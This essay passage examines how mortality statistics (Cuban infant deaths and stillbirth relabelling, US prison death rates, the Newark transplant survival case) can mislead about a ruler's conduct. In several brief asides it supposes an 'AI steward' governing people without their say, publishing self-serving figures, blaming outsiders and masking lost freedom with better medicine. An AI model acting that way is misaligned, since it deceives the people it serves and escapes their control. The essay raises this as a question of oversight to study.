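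Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), said on a visit to Havana in November 2026 that life expectancy had also fallen, from 78.8 years in 2020 to 74.4 in 2025. According to Deccan Chronicle's *WHO Chief Urges US To Lift Cuba Sanctions Amid Health Crisis* (2026), this was the first decline since records began in 1950.

Infant deaths account for only a small part of that drop. A baby who dies loses about 78 years of life, so one more death per thousand births lowers life expectancy by about four weeks, and six more lower it by a little under half a year. Roughly nine-tenths of the drop therefore came from deaths at older ages, and anyone who judged Cuba by infant mortality alone would have missed most of it.

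A ministry that invented its numbers would probably not have published an infant mortality rate of 9.9. The more serious suspicion concerns how Cuban doctors classify the deaths they record.

### How a newborn's death drops out of the rate

The infant mortality rate counts only deaths of babies born alive. It includes *early neonatal deaths*, which occur within seven days of birth, but excludes *late fetal deaths*, or stillbirths, in which a fetus dies in the womb after 22 weeks of pregnancy or at a weight of 500 grams or more. A doctor who records a baby that lived for an hour as stillborn therefore lowers the infant mortality rate without saving anyone.

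The table below shows the effect in an invented region where 10,000 babies are born alive and 60 of them die within a year. In the right-hand column, doctors have recorded 15 of the first-week deaths as stillbirths.

| | Correct records | 15 deaths relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Late fetal deaths | 50 | 65 |
| Live births | 10,000 | 9,985 |
| Deaths in the first week | 25 | 10 |
| Deaths in the rest of the first year | 35 | 35 |
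| Infant mortality per 1,000 live births | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Late fetal deaths per first-week death | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Late fetal and first-week deaths together | 75 | 75 |

The relabelling of first-week deaths as late fetal deaths lowers the infant mortality rate by a quarter. But it can be detected, because the ratio of late fetal to first-week deaths more than triples. The sum of the two stays the same, since each death removed from one category is added to the other.

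### Too many stillbirths for so few newborn deaths

The economist Roberto Gonzalez found this trace in Cuba's own statistics and published the result in 2015. Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) extended the method in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, comparing Cuba with European countries whose health agencies record first-week deaths and late fetal deaths by the same definitions. In 2004 Cuba reported 2.13 first-week deaths per thousand births, slightly below the European average of 2.36 and below the rates in Germany and the Netherlands. It also reported nearly 13 late fetal deaths per thousand, about three times the European average and twice the rate in Latvia, the highest in Europe.

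Late fetal deaths and first-week deaths have many of the same causes, so they normally rise and fall together. In the European countries, the ratio of late fetal to first-week deaths ranged from 1.04 in Denmark to 3.03 in Spain, with an average of 1.84. Cuba's ratio was above 6 in 2004 and stayed above 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012.

The correction assumes that Cuba reports the right total of late fetal and first-week deaths, about 15.1 per thousand births, but divides it wrongly between the two. It also assumes that the true ratio of late fetal to first-week deaths lies within the European range. At Spain's ratio, one in 4.03 of these deaths would be a first-week death, or 3.7 per thousand births. At Denmark's, it would be one in 2.04, or 7.4 per thousand. Replacing the reported first-week rate of 2.13 with these figures raises infant mortality from 5.79 to about 7.4 or 11.1, very close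 to the published range of 7.45 to 11.16.

Gonzalez and Gilleskie also used the European data to estimate how the ratio depends on things like maternal deaths, low birth weight, anaemia in pregnancy and national income, and then predicted Cuba's ratio from its own values for these. The conclusions were similar.

Among the European countries in the sample, Spain had the highest ratio of late fetal deaths to first-week deaths and also the fewest first-week deaths. This suggests that a country can have a high ratio without misreporting deaths if it is very good at saving newborns. But Cuba's ratio was double Spain's, and its newborns fared worse than Spain's even in the official figures. Cuba's ratio looks even more unusual beside Latin America's. The WHO averages for the region in 2004, which Gonzalez and Gilleskie cite, were 8 late fetal deaths and 10 first-week deaths per thousand, a ratio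 below 1.

Late abortions could inflate the number of stillbirths if Cuba counted them as stillbirths. But Cuba's statistical yearbook follows international definitions which, as far as Gonzalez and Gilleskie know, exclude such abortions. Gonzalez and Gilleskie do not claim to prove deliberate falsification, and say that the available data are not enough to determine why the ratio is unusual. If doctors left some newborn deaths out of the records entirely, the true rate would be higher than the corrected one.

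A reader who distrusts all these corrections can use the sum of late fetal and first-week deaths, which doesn't change when a death is relabelled from one category to the other. For this reason, Gonzalez and Gilleskie recommend a measure that includes late fetal deaths. Cuba's combined rate was 15 per thousand, more than twice the European average of about 6.5 and not far below the Latin American 18, although Latin American countries define stillbirths in different ways. Cuba's headline rate put it with Europe, but on this measure it looks more like a good performer in its own region. The same precaution would make sense under an AI steward, or any ruler whose own staff classify deaths.

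Correcting Cuba's infant death rates lowers its estimated life expectancy only slightly. In *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) argue that Cuban health statistics overstate the government's achievements because of data manipulation. They recalculated Cuba's life tables using Gonzalez's corrected infant death rates. In the passage that Econlib quotes, life expectancy for men falls by 0.22 to 0.55 years, far less than Cuba lost between 2020 and 2025.

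Part of the recent rise in infant mortality could be due to a change in record-keeping, with doctors relabelling fewer deaths than before. But the correction for 2004 raises the official rate by a factor of 1.9 at most, and the same factor would raise a rate of 4.0 only to 7.7. Unless relabelling had become much more common since 2004, more babies must have died for the rate to reach 9.9.

### Targets for doctors, pressure on mothers

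Cuban doctors had a motive to relabel deaths. Berdine and colleagues write that physicians there receive targets for health outcomes and face penalties if they miss them. Gonzalez and Gilleskie cite fieldwork by the anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld, who documented cases of underreporting, but they add that earlier criticism of the Cuban figures relied heavily on personal accounts. The political pressure continues. Pena reports that the Communist Party demanded "immediate" action when Guantánamo's infant mortality rate reached 14. Targets can distort medical decisions in freer countries too, as when hospital staff in Newark kept a patient alive for the sake of a one-year survival figure.

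A doctor under that pressure can also act before the birth. Cuban prenatal care is unusually intensive. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Prenatal Health in Cuba* describes ultrasound scans, appointments with a nutritionist, a dentist, a geneticist and a psychologist, and home visits where doctors inspect the family's living conditions. Women who gain too little weight may have to stay in a maternity home until they recover. Most of this is plainly good for babies, but it also lets the state monitor every pregnancy closely and gives it many opportunities to influence the outcome.

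*CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports that over 99 per cent of pregnant women in Cuba have a fetal heart scan, and that many pregnancies end in abortion after doctors find a serious defect. Parents in other countries often make the same choice. But Berdine and colleagues argue that Cuban doctors also pressure women into aborting risky pregnancies to meet their targets, and cite a rate of 72.8 abortions per 100 births.

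That number alone is not evidence of pressure, since women may have abortions for many reasons, but it does mean that a little pressure could have a large effect. To use invented proportions, suppose that one abortion in twenty followed from a doctor's pressure over a risky pregnancy, and that one in ten of those babies would have died in infancy. Without that pressure, there would have been 36 more births for every thousand and 3.6 more infant deaths, and the official rate would have been about 9.1 instead of 5.8. The example shows only that pressure on mothers could matter as much as the relabelling of deaths. No study of death records can detect such pressure, because the records would be accurate.

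An abortion has the same effect on the infant mortality rate whether the woman chose it freely or gave in to her doctor. For anyone using the rate to judge a government, this is a worse problem than false records, because even corrected records would not show her reasons.

### What survives the correction

The corrected Cuban figures are still good. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the Dominican Republic* gives a rate of 25.6 for that neighbouring country in 2013, and reports that an estimated 43.8 per cent of infant deaths there went unreported in 2010. Even the top of the corrected range for Cuba, 11.16 in 2004, is less than half the Dominican figure. Gonzalez and Gilleskie find that Cuba's corrected rate is slightly lower, on average, than in countries at a similar level of economic and social development.

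How surprising Cuba's low infant mortality is depends on how poor one takes Cuba to be. According to Gonzalez and Gilleskie, average income per head in the rich OECD countries between 2001 and 2011 was nearly nine times Cuba's at market exchange rates, but only 2.4 times after adjusting for differences in prices. Admirers who say that a very poor country matched the rich world's infant mortality rely on the official death rate and the larger of these two income gaps.

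Real health services contributed to Cuba's low infant mortality. Binns (2013) reports one doctor for every 165 people in 2004, family doctors covering 99 per cent of the population, and vaccination against 12 diseases. Nearly all births take place in health institutions. According to *Facts & Figures*, the share of babies born underweight fell from 8.2 per cent in 1985 to 5.1 per cent in 2013. Relabelling deaths would not produce that fall, though aborting risky pregnancies might have contributed to it.

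*The virtues of repression*, a published reply to Berdine and colleagues, accepts their adjustments for the sake of argument and still finds Cuba's indicators "excellent by global standards". It describes a regime that kept its promises on health care, education, food and housing while consistently violating civil and political rights. The critics later came to a similar view of Cuba's health record. In *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes*, Geloso, Berdine and Powell (2020) write that Cuba's life expectancy and infant mortality surpass those of advanced economies even after adjustment for possible manipulation. This seems too generous on infant mortality, since the corrected rate for 2004 is well above the OECD's average of 4.3 for the decade.

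### Who deserves the credit, and the blame

A low infant mortality rate does not prove that the government lowered it. In *The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality*, Bologna Pavlik and Geloso (2018) tried to estimate what the rate would have been without the revolution. They compared Cuba with a *synthetic control*, a weighted blend of other countries chosen to resemble Cuba before the revolution. Cuba's infant mortality rose relative to this blend in the first years of the new regime, then partly returned to trend after Soviet aid began. They ran a second comparison starting when the Soviet collapse ended the aid, and concluded that the aid had played no important role.

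If they are right, Cuban babies would have done at least as well without the revolution. McGuire and Frankel partly disagree. They stress Cuba's early lead, but they also argue that the revolutionary government's work among the poor, including health care, sanitation, clean water and schooling, contributed decisively to Cuba having the lowest infant mortality in Latin America in 1995. Both views could be right if another government would have achieved similar gains by other means. The early rise is also uncertain, because the new government may simply have registered more of the rural deaths, as Soviet officials may have done in the 1970s.

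The same argument is now going on about the decline. According to The Straits Times' *WHO chief calls on US to lift oil blockade on Cuba* (2026), the Cuban government says American sanctions have caused power cuts of 20 hours or more a day and shortages of medicine, and have worsened infant mortality. The US government replies that food and medicine are legally exempt, and says the blockade is meant to bring political change. The oil blockade began in January 2026, according to Times of Suriname's *WHO chief urges US to lift sanctions on Cuba*, so it can't explain the figures for 2025. The older trade embargo dates from 1962, so it was already in force when infant mortality was 4 per 1,000 live births, although its effects may have grown as the economy weakened.

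Tedros blamed both the blockade and the Cuban government. *Health Should Never Be A Casualty Of Politics* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that he praised Cuba's universal system built on primary care and called for an end to the blockade. *Life Expectancy in Cuba Plummets for the First Time Since 1950* (Garcia, 2026) also quotes him as saying it is crucial "for the government to recognize internal problems". Garcia adds that Cuba lost nearly 30,800 doctors, more than a quarter of the total, to emigration between 2021 and 2024. That loss came before the blockade and undermines the Cuban model, which depends on having a great many doctors.

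People on both sides of this dispute tend to switch standards. A supporter who credits the government with the infant mortality rate of 4.0 but blames Washington for the 9.9 needs a reason for treating the two figures differently. So does an opponent who blames the government for the 9.9 but gives it no credit for the 4.0. An AI steward that published its own mortality figures could likewise take credit for good years and blame outsiders for bad ones.

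### The same rulers at 38.7, 4 and 9.9

The Communist Party has ruled Cuba throughout the official series. Infant mortality fell from 38.7 to about 4 and then climbed to 9.9, and Cubans could not vote the party out at any of these points. Whatever caused the changes, the rate did not track political freedom. This does little to weaken Sen's case for mortality as an indicator of economic success, since the recent figures reflect an economic collapse.

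Cuba also gives a rough idea of how likely life expectancy would be to rise under an AI steward that kept people powerless. Even by critics' figures, health there improved for several decades under unaccountable rulers, so the chance is probably fairly high and a rise would be weak evidence of benevolence. The decline since 2020 is some evidence that the chance is lower, but the sanctions make it hard to know how strong that evidence is.

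Unfree rule may even improve a country's health figures. Berdine and colleagues note that a centrally planned economy can put more resources into health than its people would choose, leaving less for things they want more. Cuba spent 11.1 per cent of national income on health care, and 0.8 per cent of its population worked as physicians. Some democracies spend as much, so the share alone doesn't prove that the planners overrode anybody. Many Cubans might have voted for it, but they never had the chance, and the infant mortality rate would have been the same if most of them had wanted something else.

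## Prisons and zoos: when confinement lengthens life

Cuba's figures cannot show whether taking away people's freedom lengthened their lives, because much else in the country changed at the same time. Prisons allow a more direct test. A prison controls where people sleep, what they eat, whom they meet and which doctor they see, and its staff record who dies. If a keeper can lengthen life by confining people, death rates should sometimes be lower inside prison than outside.

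In the United States, prisoners often have lower death rates than people outside prison, and for Black men the difference is very large. Researchers disagree about whether the benefit lasts after release. Their results depend largely on which deaths they count and whom they compare prisoners with.

### Death rates inside and outside

Mumola (2007), in *Medical Causes of Death in State Prisons, 2001-2004*, counted 12,129 deaths for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Leaving out executions, 250 of every 100,000 state prisoners died each year, 19 per cent fewer than the 308 per 100,000 among US residents aged 15 to 64. For Black people the gap was far wider, with 206 deaths per 100,000 in prison and 484 outside. White and Hispanic prisoners died slightly more often than white and Hispanic people outside.

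These comparisons don't adjust for age, which can make them badly misleading. *California's Public Safety Realignment Act and prisoner mortality* reports that the state's prison death rate rose from 247.7 per 100,000 in 2010 to 266.0 in 2013, but the age-adjusted rate fell from 223.9 to 202.9. The prisoners had grown older on average, which hid the improvement.

Mumola's figures allow a rough correction for age and sex. If prisoners under 65 had died at the same rate as other Americans of their age, about 207 per 100,000 would have died each year. About 214 did, so the 19 per cent advantage disappears. But more than nine in ten prisoners are men, who die at higher rates than women, and allowing for that raises the expected figure to about 250. On this estimate, prisoners died about 15 per cent less often than people of the same age and sex outside.

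The benefit also depends on age. Prisoners aged 15 to 24 died at less than half the rate of other Americans their age (34 per 100,000 against 81), but those aged 55 to 64 died at a rate 56 per cent higher than that of their peers outside prison.

For Black men, adjusting for age barely changes the result. *State-level variation in the imprisonment-mortality relationship, 2001−2010* (Wildeman, Noonan and colleagues, 2016) calculates what death rates would be among men aged 18 to 54 in nine states if prisoners and everyone else had the same mix of ages. The table gives annual deaths per 100,000 in four of those states.

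| State | Black men in prison | Black men outside | White men in prison | White men outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 139 | 451 | 180 | 250 |
| Georgia | 159 | 428 | 197 | 291 |
| New York | 186 | 405 | 185 | 214 |
| South Carolina | 198 | 514 | 300 | 322 |

Wherever the researchers could make the comparison, Black men in prison died at less than half the rate of Black men outside. They also died at a lower rate than white men outside, although in some states that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Women gained less from prison, and in New York, Hispanic women in prison died at over three times the rate of Hispanic women outside, though this figure is based on only 20 deaths.

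Patterson's earlier study, *Incarcerating death* (2010), found the same pattern for Black men. It estimated that between 1985 and 1998, working-age Black men died less often in prison than outside, while white men died more often. The large gap between the two groups outside prison essentially disappeared inside it. Morris (2011), in *Do black men get better health care behind bars?*, reports Patterson's finding that in 1996–98, Black men outside prison lost almost twice as many years of life between 18 and 65 as Black men inside. The finding for white men is less consistent, since Wildeman and colleagues later found them better off in prison too.

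### What prison protects people from

A prisoner can't crash a car, is less likely to overdose, and has a legal right to medical care. Each probably lowers prisoners' death rate, but it is hard to say by how much.

Road deaths account for part of the gap. Without transport deaths, Mumola's outside rate falls from 308 to 289, which closes a third of the unadjusted gap. Patterson removed both gun and car deaths from the outside figures, which explained some but not all of the difference for Black men. Patterson suggests that Black men outside prison may have been dying for lack of basic health care.

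The US constitution requires prisons to provide health care, and many prisoners had little of it before they were imprisoned. Medical staff had examined 94 per cent of the prisoners in Mumola's data who died of illness, and 93 per cent had received medication for the illness that killed them. These figures show that most had contact with medical care, but they don't measure its quality. In 2011 the US Supreme Court acknowledged that overcrowding and inadequate care were creating deadly conditions in prisons (Sykes, Chavez and Strong, 2025, *Death and disappearance*).

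Prisoners may also have been healthier to begin with, in which case prison would not be the reason they lived longer. Wildeman and colleagues consider this highly unlikely given newer research. About half of male prisoners report a chronic illness, and two-thirds of the deaths from illness that Mumola counted came from conditions prisoners already had on arrival.

Wildeman and colleagues attribute the very low ratios for Black men mainly to the high death rate outside prison. The ratios therefore reflect the neighbourhoods these men came from at least as much as the prisons. Taking people out of danger can make a keeper look good on this measure, most of all where the danger was greatest.

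Where prisons are more dangerous, the advantage disappears. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality during and following incarceration in Brazil* reports 423 deaths per 100,000 a year among men in closed prisons, against 321 among men outside, after adjusting for age. The prisoners were a tenth as likely to die in traffic accidents, but more than twice as likely to die by violence or suicide and seven times as likely to die of tuberculosis. Confinement removes some hazards everywhere, but whether people live longer depends on the conditions their keepers create.

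American prisons may also be losing part of their advantage. Ennis, Porter and Carson write that state prisoners still die at lower rates than comparable residents from most causes, but not from cancer, suicide or homicide. If so, protection from homicide can no longer explain much of the prisoners' lower mortality.

### The weeks after release

A prison's death rate leaves out deaths after release, when the risk of dying is high. *Individual- and Area-Level Incarceration and Mortality* (Khatri, Hakes and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2007 study by Binswanger and colleagues, which found that people released from prison in Washington State were 12.7 times as likely as other residents to die in their first two weeks out. Their risk of dying from an overdose was 129 times as high, according to *Return to drug use and overdose after release from prison*.

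Prison contributes to these overdoses. People who stop using heroin lose their tolerance for it, so a dose they used to take routinely can kill them. *Meta-analysis of drug-related deaths soon after release from prison*, which combines six studies, finds that drug-related deaths were three to eight times as likely in the first two weeks after release as in the following ten weeks. Prison therefore only postpones some overdoses, and its own statistics don't include the resulting deaths. A prison also lowers its recorded death rate when it releases an inmate who is dying.

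An invented example shows how much the result depends on when we stop counting deaths. Suppose 100,000 men serve one year each, and prison halves their death rate from the 500 per 100,000 a year that is ordinary for men outside. After release, they die at 12.7 times the ordinary rate for two weeks, and at an average of 3.5 times the ordinary rate over the whole first year, the overall ratio that Sykes and colleagues cite from Washington.

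| Deaths counted | Expected at the ordinary rate | Deaths among the prisoners | Apparent effect of prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| In custody only | 500 | 250 | 250 fewer |
| Custody and two weeks after | 519 | 494 | 25 fewer |
| Custody and one year after | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 more |

Deaths in the first two weeks after release cancel almost all of the survival benefit of a year in prison, and by the end of the first year after release, prison seems to have caused a thousand deaths.

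That last row is calculated as if these men would have died at the ordinary rate without prison. Many of them used drugs, were poor or lived among violent people, so their risk of death was probably already higher. If it was 3.5 times the ordinary rate, 3,500 of them would have died over the two years without prison. With the same 2,000 deaths, prison would then have saved 1,500 lives. Counting deaths over a longer period helps, but not much without a good estimate of how long the same people would have lived in freedom.

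### Over a whole life

Studies nearly always find that former prisoners die younger than the general population. Khatri and colleagues followed 3.26 million American adults from 2008 to 2019. Those who were in prison or jail at the start had a 39 per cent higher risk of death and about three times the risk of a fatal overdose, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Counties that jailed more people also had slightly higher death rates, even among residents who were not incarcerated, and a prison's own figures would not include any harm to those residents.

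*New research* (Widra, 2026) describes a study by Carmen Gutierrez and colleagues of nearly 14,000 Americans over 50. People who had ever been incarcerated, even briefly, could expect to live nearly six years less than similar people who had not. The comparison adjusts for poverty and health in childhood, but people who were incarcerated may still differ in many other ways from those who were not.

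Black Americans appear to gain the most from prison in the custody figures, but they also appear to lose the most over a lifetime. Bovell-Ammon, Xuan and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Incarceration With Mortality by Race*, followed 7,974 people from 1979 to 2018 and found that incarceration was associated with a 65 per cent higher death rate among Black participants. They found no association among the other participants.

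*The Dose–Response of Time Served in Prison on Mortality* (Patterson, 2013) followed 111,509 people released on parole in New York between 1989 and 1993. To avoid comparing prisoners with the general population, it compared parolees who had served longer with those who had served less. Each extra year in prison raised the odds of dying on parole by 15.6 per cent, which Patterson converts into a loss of about two years of life expectancy for every year served.

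The first of these findings is easier to believe than the second. Patterson got the figure of two years by raising the risk of death at every later age. But the same study found that the extra risk wears off after about two-thirds of the time served, or eight months for someone who served a year. About 870 in 100,000 of these parolees died per year. Raising that rate by 15.6 per cent for eight months would cause roughly 90 extra deaths per 100,000 people. If each person who died lost 45 years, the average loss across all parolees would be about two weeks. The loss could be several times that, since the risk is highest just after release, but it would still be far less than two years.

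Two other studies compare more similar groups, and both find that prison lengthens life. *The Effect of Incarceration on Mortality* (Norris, Pecenco and Weaver, 2024) uses Ohio records from 1992 to 2017 to compare people sent to prison with similar defendants who were not. It finds that the risk of death halved during imprisonment, with large falls in murders, overdoses and natural deaths. The risk did not rise above its earlier level after release, so the prisoners lived longer overall. Former prisoners can still have high death rates, because these results suggest they were already at high risk before prison.

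Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2022), in *The Health Effects of Prison*, studied two Swedish reforms in the 1990s that left sentences unchanged but required prisoners to serve two-thirds of them instead of half. The reforms created something like an experiment, because a man with a two-year sentence now spent sixteen months inside instead of twelve, for reasons unrelated to his health or character. They found that the extra time reduced the risk of death, especially for younger people and those in prison for the first time. Prisoners also used more health care and joined more programmes.

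These results deserve more weight than the comparisons with the general population, because the people they compare differ less in other respects. They don't justify a conclusion about all prisons, since Swedish prisons differ from American ones, Ohio is only one state, and the findings on Black Americans still need explaining. But confinement does not seem to necessarily shorten life, at least for people whose lives outside are dangerous. Norris and colleagues sensibly conclude that policy should reduce those dangers by means other than prison.

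### When the keeper counts the dead

Another weakness of prison death rates is that prisons supply the figures. Sykes and colleagues found that life expectancy at age 20 among male prisoners rose by about nine months between 2000–04 and 2010–14, with Black men gaining most. But when they compared the federal data with the states' own reports, they found so many deaths missing that they doubt whether the racial gap narrowed. In 2022 a Senate subcommittee reported that at least 990 deaths in American prisons and jails had gone unreported in 2021, including 341 in state prisons.

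Missing deaths are unlikely to explain the main finding. If Mumola's data had missed a tenth of deaths, the true rate for Black prisoners would have been about 229 instead of 206, still less than half the outside rate. Missing deaths matter much more for small changes over time, which a ruler would usually cite as evidence of progress. State reports and a Senate subcommittee at least provided a check on the prison death counts.

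### The same exchange in a zoo

Zoo animals undergo a similar exchange. They get regular food, veterinary care and protection from predators, but lose the chance to roam, hunt or leave. If the prison results also apply to zoos, captivity should add the most to the lifespans of animals that face the most danger in the wild. A small antelope, which predators threaten throughout its life, could live much longer in a zoo. Adult elephants have almost no natural predators, so a zoo has less danger to remove, and any harm from captivity should be easier to see in their age at death.

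The antelope's longer life would still be weak evidence of how well it was living. A healthy animal that paces the same few metres of fence all day adds as much to average lifespan as one that doesn't. As with rulers, short lives are stronger evidence of a bad keeper than long lives are of a good one.

Unlike zoo animals, people can say what they think of the arrangement, but their answers may not settle the question either if they have grown used to it.

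### Does losing control shorten life?

Death rates could still reflect lost freedom indirectly, if having no control over one's life tended to shorten it. Chronic stress might damage the heart, for instance, or despair might lead to suicide. Mortality figures would then include some of the harm done by a ruler who kept people safe but powerless.

Ordinary prison data can't isolate such an effect, because imprisonment changes so many things at once. It is somewhat better to compare prisoners who have different amounts of control. Prisoners in restrictive housing, or solitary confinement, spend most of the day alone in a cell and lose most of the few choices other prisoners have, but the same institution provides their food and medical care.

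*Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* reports that former prisoners who had spent more than 14 days in restrictive housing died at a 34 per cent higher rate after release than those who had spent none. For those who had spent up to 14 days, the rate was 17 per cent higher. Suicide was 81 per cent more likely in the group with the longer stays. If isolation caused the harm, we would expect mortality to rise with time spent in it, as it did here.

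The case is weaker than it looks because prisons don't choose people for isolation at random, and the study's adjustments for factors such as age and past convictions may not capture how those chosen differ from other prisoners. The longer-stay group was also 61 per cent more likely to be murdered after release. Isolation alone seems unlikely to explain that, and it's more plausible that many of these people led more violent lives to begin with. Isolation also takes away company as well as control, so loneliness may be what causes the extra deaths.

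In Sweden, however, older prisoners became less likely to die of circulatory disease as they served more of their sentences, and in Ohio natural deaths fell sharply during imprisonment. If losing control seriously damaged the heart, longer imprisonment should bring more deaths from heart disease. These results suggest that decent medical care can outweigh whatever harm losing control does, though they don't show that losing control is harmless.

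Even if losing control does raise death rates by 34 per cent, better medicine could hide the effect. In rich countries an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age, so raising everyone's risk by 34 per cent is like making everyone about three and a half years older, and would lower life expectancy by about as much. A sudden loss of that size would be obvious if nothing else changed, since it is only a little less than Cuba lost between 2020 and 2025. But if an AI steward took away people's control and also halved death rates with better medicine, the medicine would add about eight years, the loss of control would remove three and a half, and life expectancy would still rise by four and a half. To detect the loss, we would need to know how long people would have lived if they had received the same medicine and kept their freedom.

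Within one country, researchers might estimate this by comparing people whom the steward controlled closely with people it left alone, but they could not do so if it governed everyone in the same way. The steward could also remove the evidence without giving back any control, by treating the high blood pressure and preventing the suicides. The better its medicine, the less the loss of control would affect mortality. Mortality might therefore reveal a powerless population if the steward were careless, but it would be a poor way to detect one if the steward were competent, which is the harder case to recognise.

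### Counting years in prison as years lost

A more direct approach is to include freedom in the measure. *Years of Life Lost to Prison* (2008) does this with Sullivan's method, a way of calculating healthy life expectancy. It replaces the share of people who are ill at each age with the share who are in prison.

*Years of life lost to prison* reports that in 2000, 9,885 of every 100,000 Black American men aged 18 to 44 were in prison. That age range spans 27 years, so at those rates Black men who lived through all of them would spend an average of 27 × 0.099 = 2.7 years in prison. For white men the rate was 1,481 per 100,000, which gives 0.4 years. In an ordinary life table, all these years count as fully lived, and if prison lowers the death rate, imprisonment even counts as a gain.

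The study's headline totals show a larger loss because they count all the years each prisoner has left until age 45, so a 20-year-old man due for release next month counts as losing 25 years. The average time spent in prison is a fairer measure, and demographers could report it next to life expectancy in any country that publishes its prison population by age.

Counting years of freedom works for prisons because anyone can tell who is locked in one. If an AI steward made the major decisions for everybody, people might be able to go where they liked but still have no say in how they were governed. Somebody would have to decide whether those years counted as free. If the steward decided, it could count them all as free and report that no one had lost any time to confinement.

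## Newark, 2018: a patient kept alive for a one-year survival figure

For years, regulators judged American transplant programmes by the share of patients still alive one year after surgery. This measure left out deaths even a day past the one-year mark, just as a prison's death rate omits people who die just after release. In 2019, doctors in Newark, New Jersey, discussed keeping a man alive until one year after his surgery.

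Darryl Young, a Navy veteran and former truck driver, received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support* (2019) describes what followed, using recordings of staff meetings, medical records and interviews with eight current and former employees.

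At a meeting in April 2019, a cardiologist asked about Young. Mark Zucker, who directed the heart and lung transplant programmes, replied, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." June 30 was the date of the next report from the national registry of transplant outcomes. Zucker also warned staff not to offer the family palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than survival, until September, when a full year would have passed. He himself called this "very unethical." When a colleague asked whether the family had requested an end to treatment, Zucker said the team had refused them nothing, but added, "We just haven't raised withdrawing it."

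Six of the 38 people who received hearts at Newark in 2018 had already died, which put one-year survival at 84.2 per cent. Young's death would have lowered it to 81.6 per cent, against a national figure of 91.5. In May Zucker called keeping him alive a "very practical solution", because "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". Zucker said the hospital's chief operating officer had agreed by July to house Young indefinitely "so that he doesn't become a mortality".

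The anniversary affected other patients too. Three people familiar with the case of Yosry Awad, another heart recipient, said staff kept him in hospital over a holiday weekend without a medical reason. According to his record, he would stay until 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary". A surgeon recalled a lung recipient who stayed until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died that day.

### What his sister knew

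Young had chosen his sister Andrea to make his medical decisions if he could not. About three weeks after the operation, she asked for a meeting with his doctors and spent six hours reading neurology textbooks from her local library to prepare. Around then, a cardiologist told her that a scan showed damage in every part of the brain, "but just a very small part of each section". This gave her hope. In late May, a social worker mentioned a dangerous fungal infection that doctors had been treating since at least early March. Nobody asked her what care she wanted for her brother until late July, in a ten-minute conversation as she was leaving to collect her children from school.

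The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs federal health insurance, investigated after these reports appeared. ProPublica's *Federal Regulators* describes the agency's December 2019 findings. In the file of a patient whose details matched Young's, doctors had written "prognosis is not great" in March and "overall prognosis is poor" in June. Inspectors found no evidence that anyone had told his next of kin. The hospital disputed this, saying its records showed that staff had repeatedly informed the family of his condition and options. It had earlier said that excerpts from long medical discussions could distort what the speakers meant.

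The inspectors also found that three patients, the last of whom was Young, had suffered brain damage within seven months, apparently from similar causes. After the first case, in March 2018, the hospital's own review recommended checking its blood pressure monitoring equipment. A second patient was injured less than a month later, and the hospital made the same recommendation. Inspectors found no sign that anyone had checked the equipment after either case.

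CMS declared that patients had been in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious finding. The hospital objected, but it set up a committee to oversee the programme and had quality reviewers report to hospital management instead of the programme's leaders. It also put Zucker on leave. Regulators lifted the designation after the hospital changed its policies.

So the poor survival figure had probably been a good warning of real problems in the operating theatre. The doctors on the recordings were right to worry about it, but they tried to keep one more death out of the figure while, according to the inspectors, the hospital failed to carry out its own safety recommendations.

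Young died on 12 September 2022, almost four years after the transplant, as ProPublica later reported. His sister has sued the hospital for malpractice.

### How one death could change a programme's standing

CMS set out its survival requirement in *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007), after federal inspectors had called for continuing checks on heart transplant centres. Because the raw survival rate would have been unfair to hospitals that took sicker patients, the registry estimated how many deaths to expect within a year, given a programme's patients and organs, and CMS compared this estimate with the actual number.

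The American Society of Transplantation's *CMS Issues Memo on Revised Guidelines for Solid Organ Transplant Program Outcomes* (2016) describes the original limit, under which deaths or organ failures could not exceed 1.5 times the expected number. Schwartz's *CMS Regulatory Changes* gives the version CMS enforced from January 2017. A programme failed if it exceeded 1.85 times the expected number, had more than three deaths above the expected number, and had a result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

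Suppose Newark's 38 patients were of average risk. At the national death rate of 8.5 per cent, 3.23 of them would die within a year.

| Test | Programme fails if | Six deaths | Seven deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths ÷ expected deaths | above 1.85 | 1.86 | 2.17 |
| Deaths − expected deaths | above 3 | 2.77 | 3.77 |
| Chance of at least this many deaths by luck | below 5% | 11% | 4.6% |

The programme passes overall with six deaths, failing only one of the three tests, but a seventh death makes it fail all three. The real reports pooled two and a half years of transplants, so better results from 2017 would have partly offset a bad 2018, and Zucker may have overestimated the danger. But Newark was one of the 20 largest heart programmes in the country, and smaller ones had even fewer patients, so each death lowered their survival rate more.

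Kasiske (2016) explains that a transplant programme risked losing its Medicare funding if it exceeded the limit in its current report and in one of the four before it. According to Schwartz, CMS disregarded the earlier reports from 2017, so it would notify a programme and ask for newer data after one bad report. ProPublica found that more than 20 transplant programmes had lost Medicare funding in a decade, and most of them closed. Another 40 signed improvement agreements, which Zucker expected to cost $2 million.

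### What a cut-off date leaves out

Imagine two hospitals that each transplant 100 hearts. At Northside, ten patients die within weeks and the other 90 live for 15 more years. At Southside, eight die within weeks and the other 92 live for five. Southside has the better one-year survival, 92 per cent against 90, although its patients gained 460 years of life between them and Northside's gained 1,350. (Britain's formula for allocating livers has a related limit, since it counts survival only up to five years.)

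An earlier cut-off misses more deaths. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator*, a study of cancer surgery in Japan, found that the 30-day death rate captured only 39 to 53 per cent of deaths related to the operation, depending on the type of surgery. Hospitals had to count for four or five months to capture 90 per cent.

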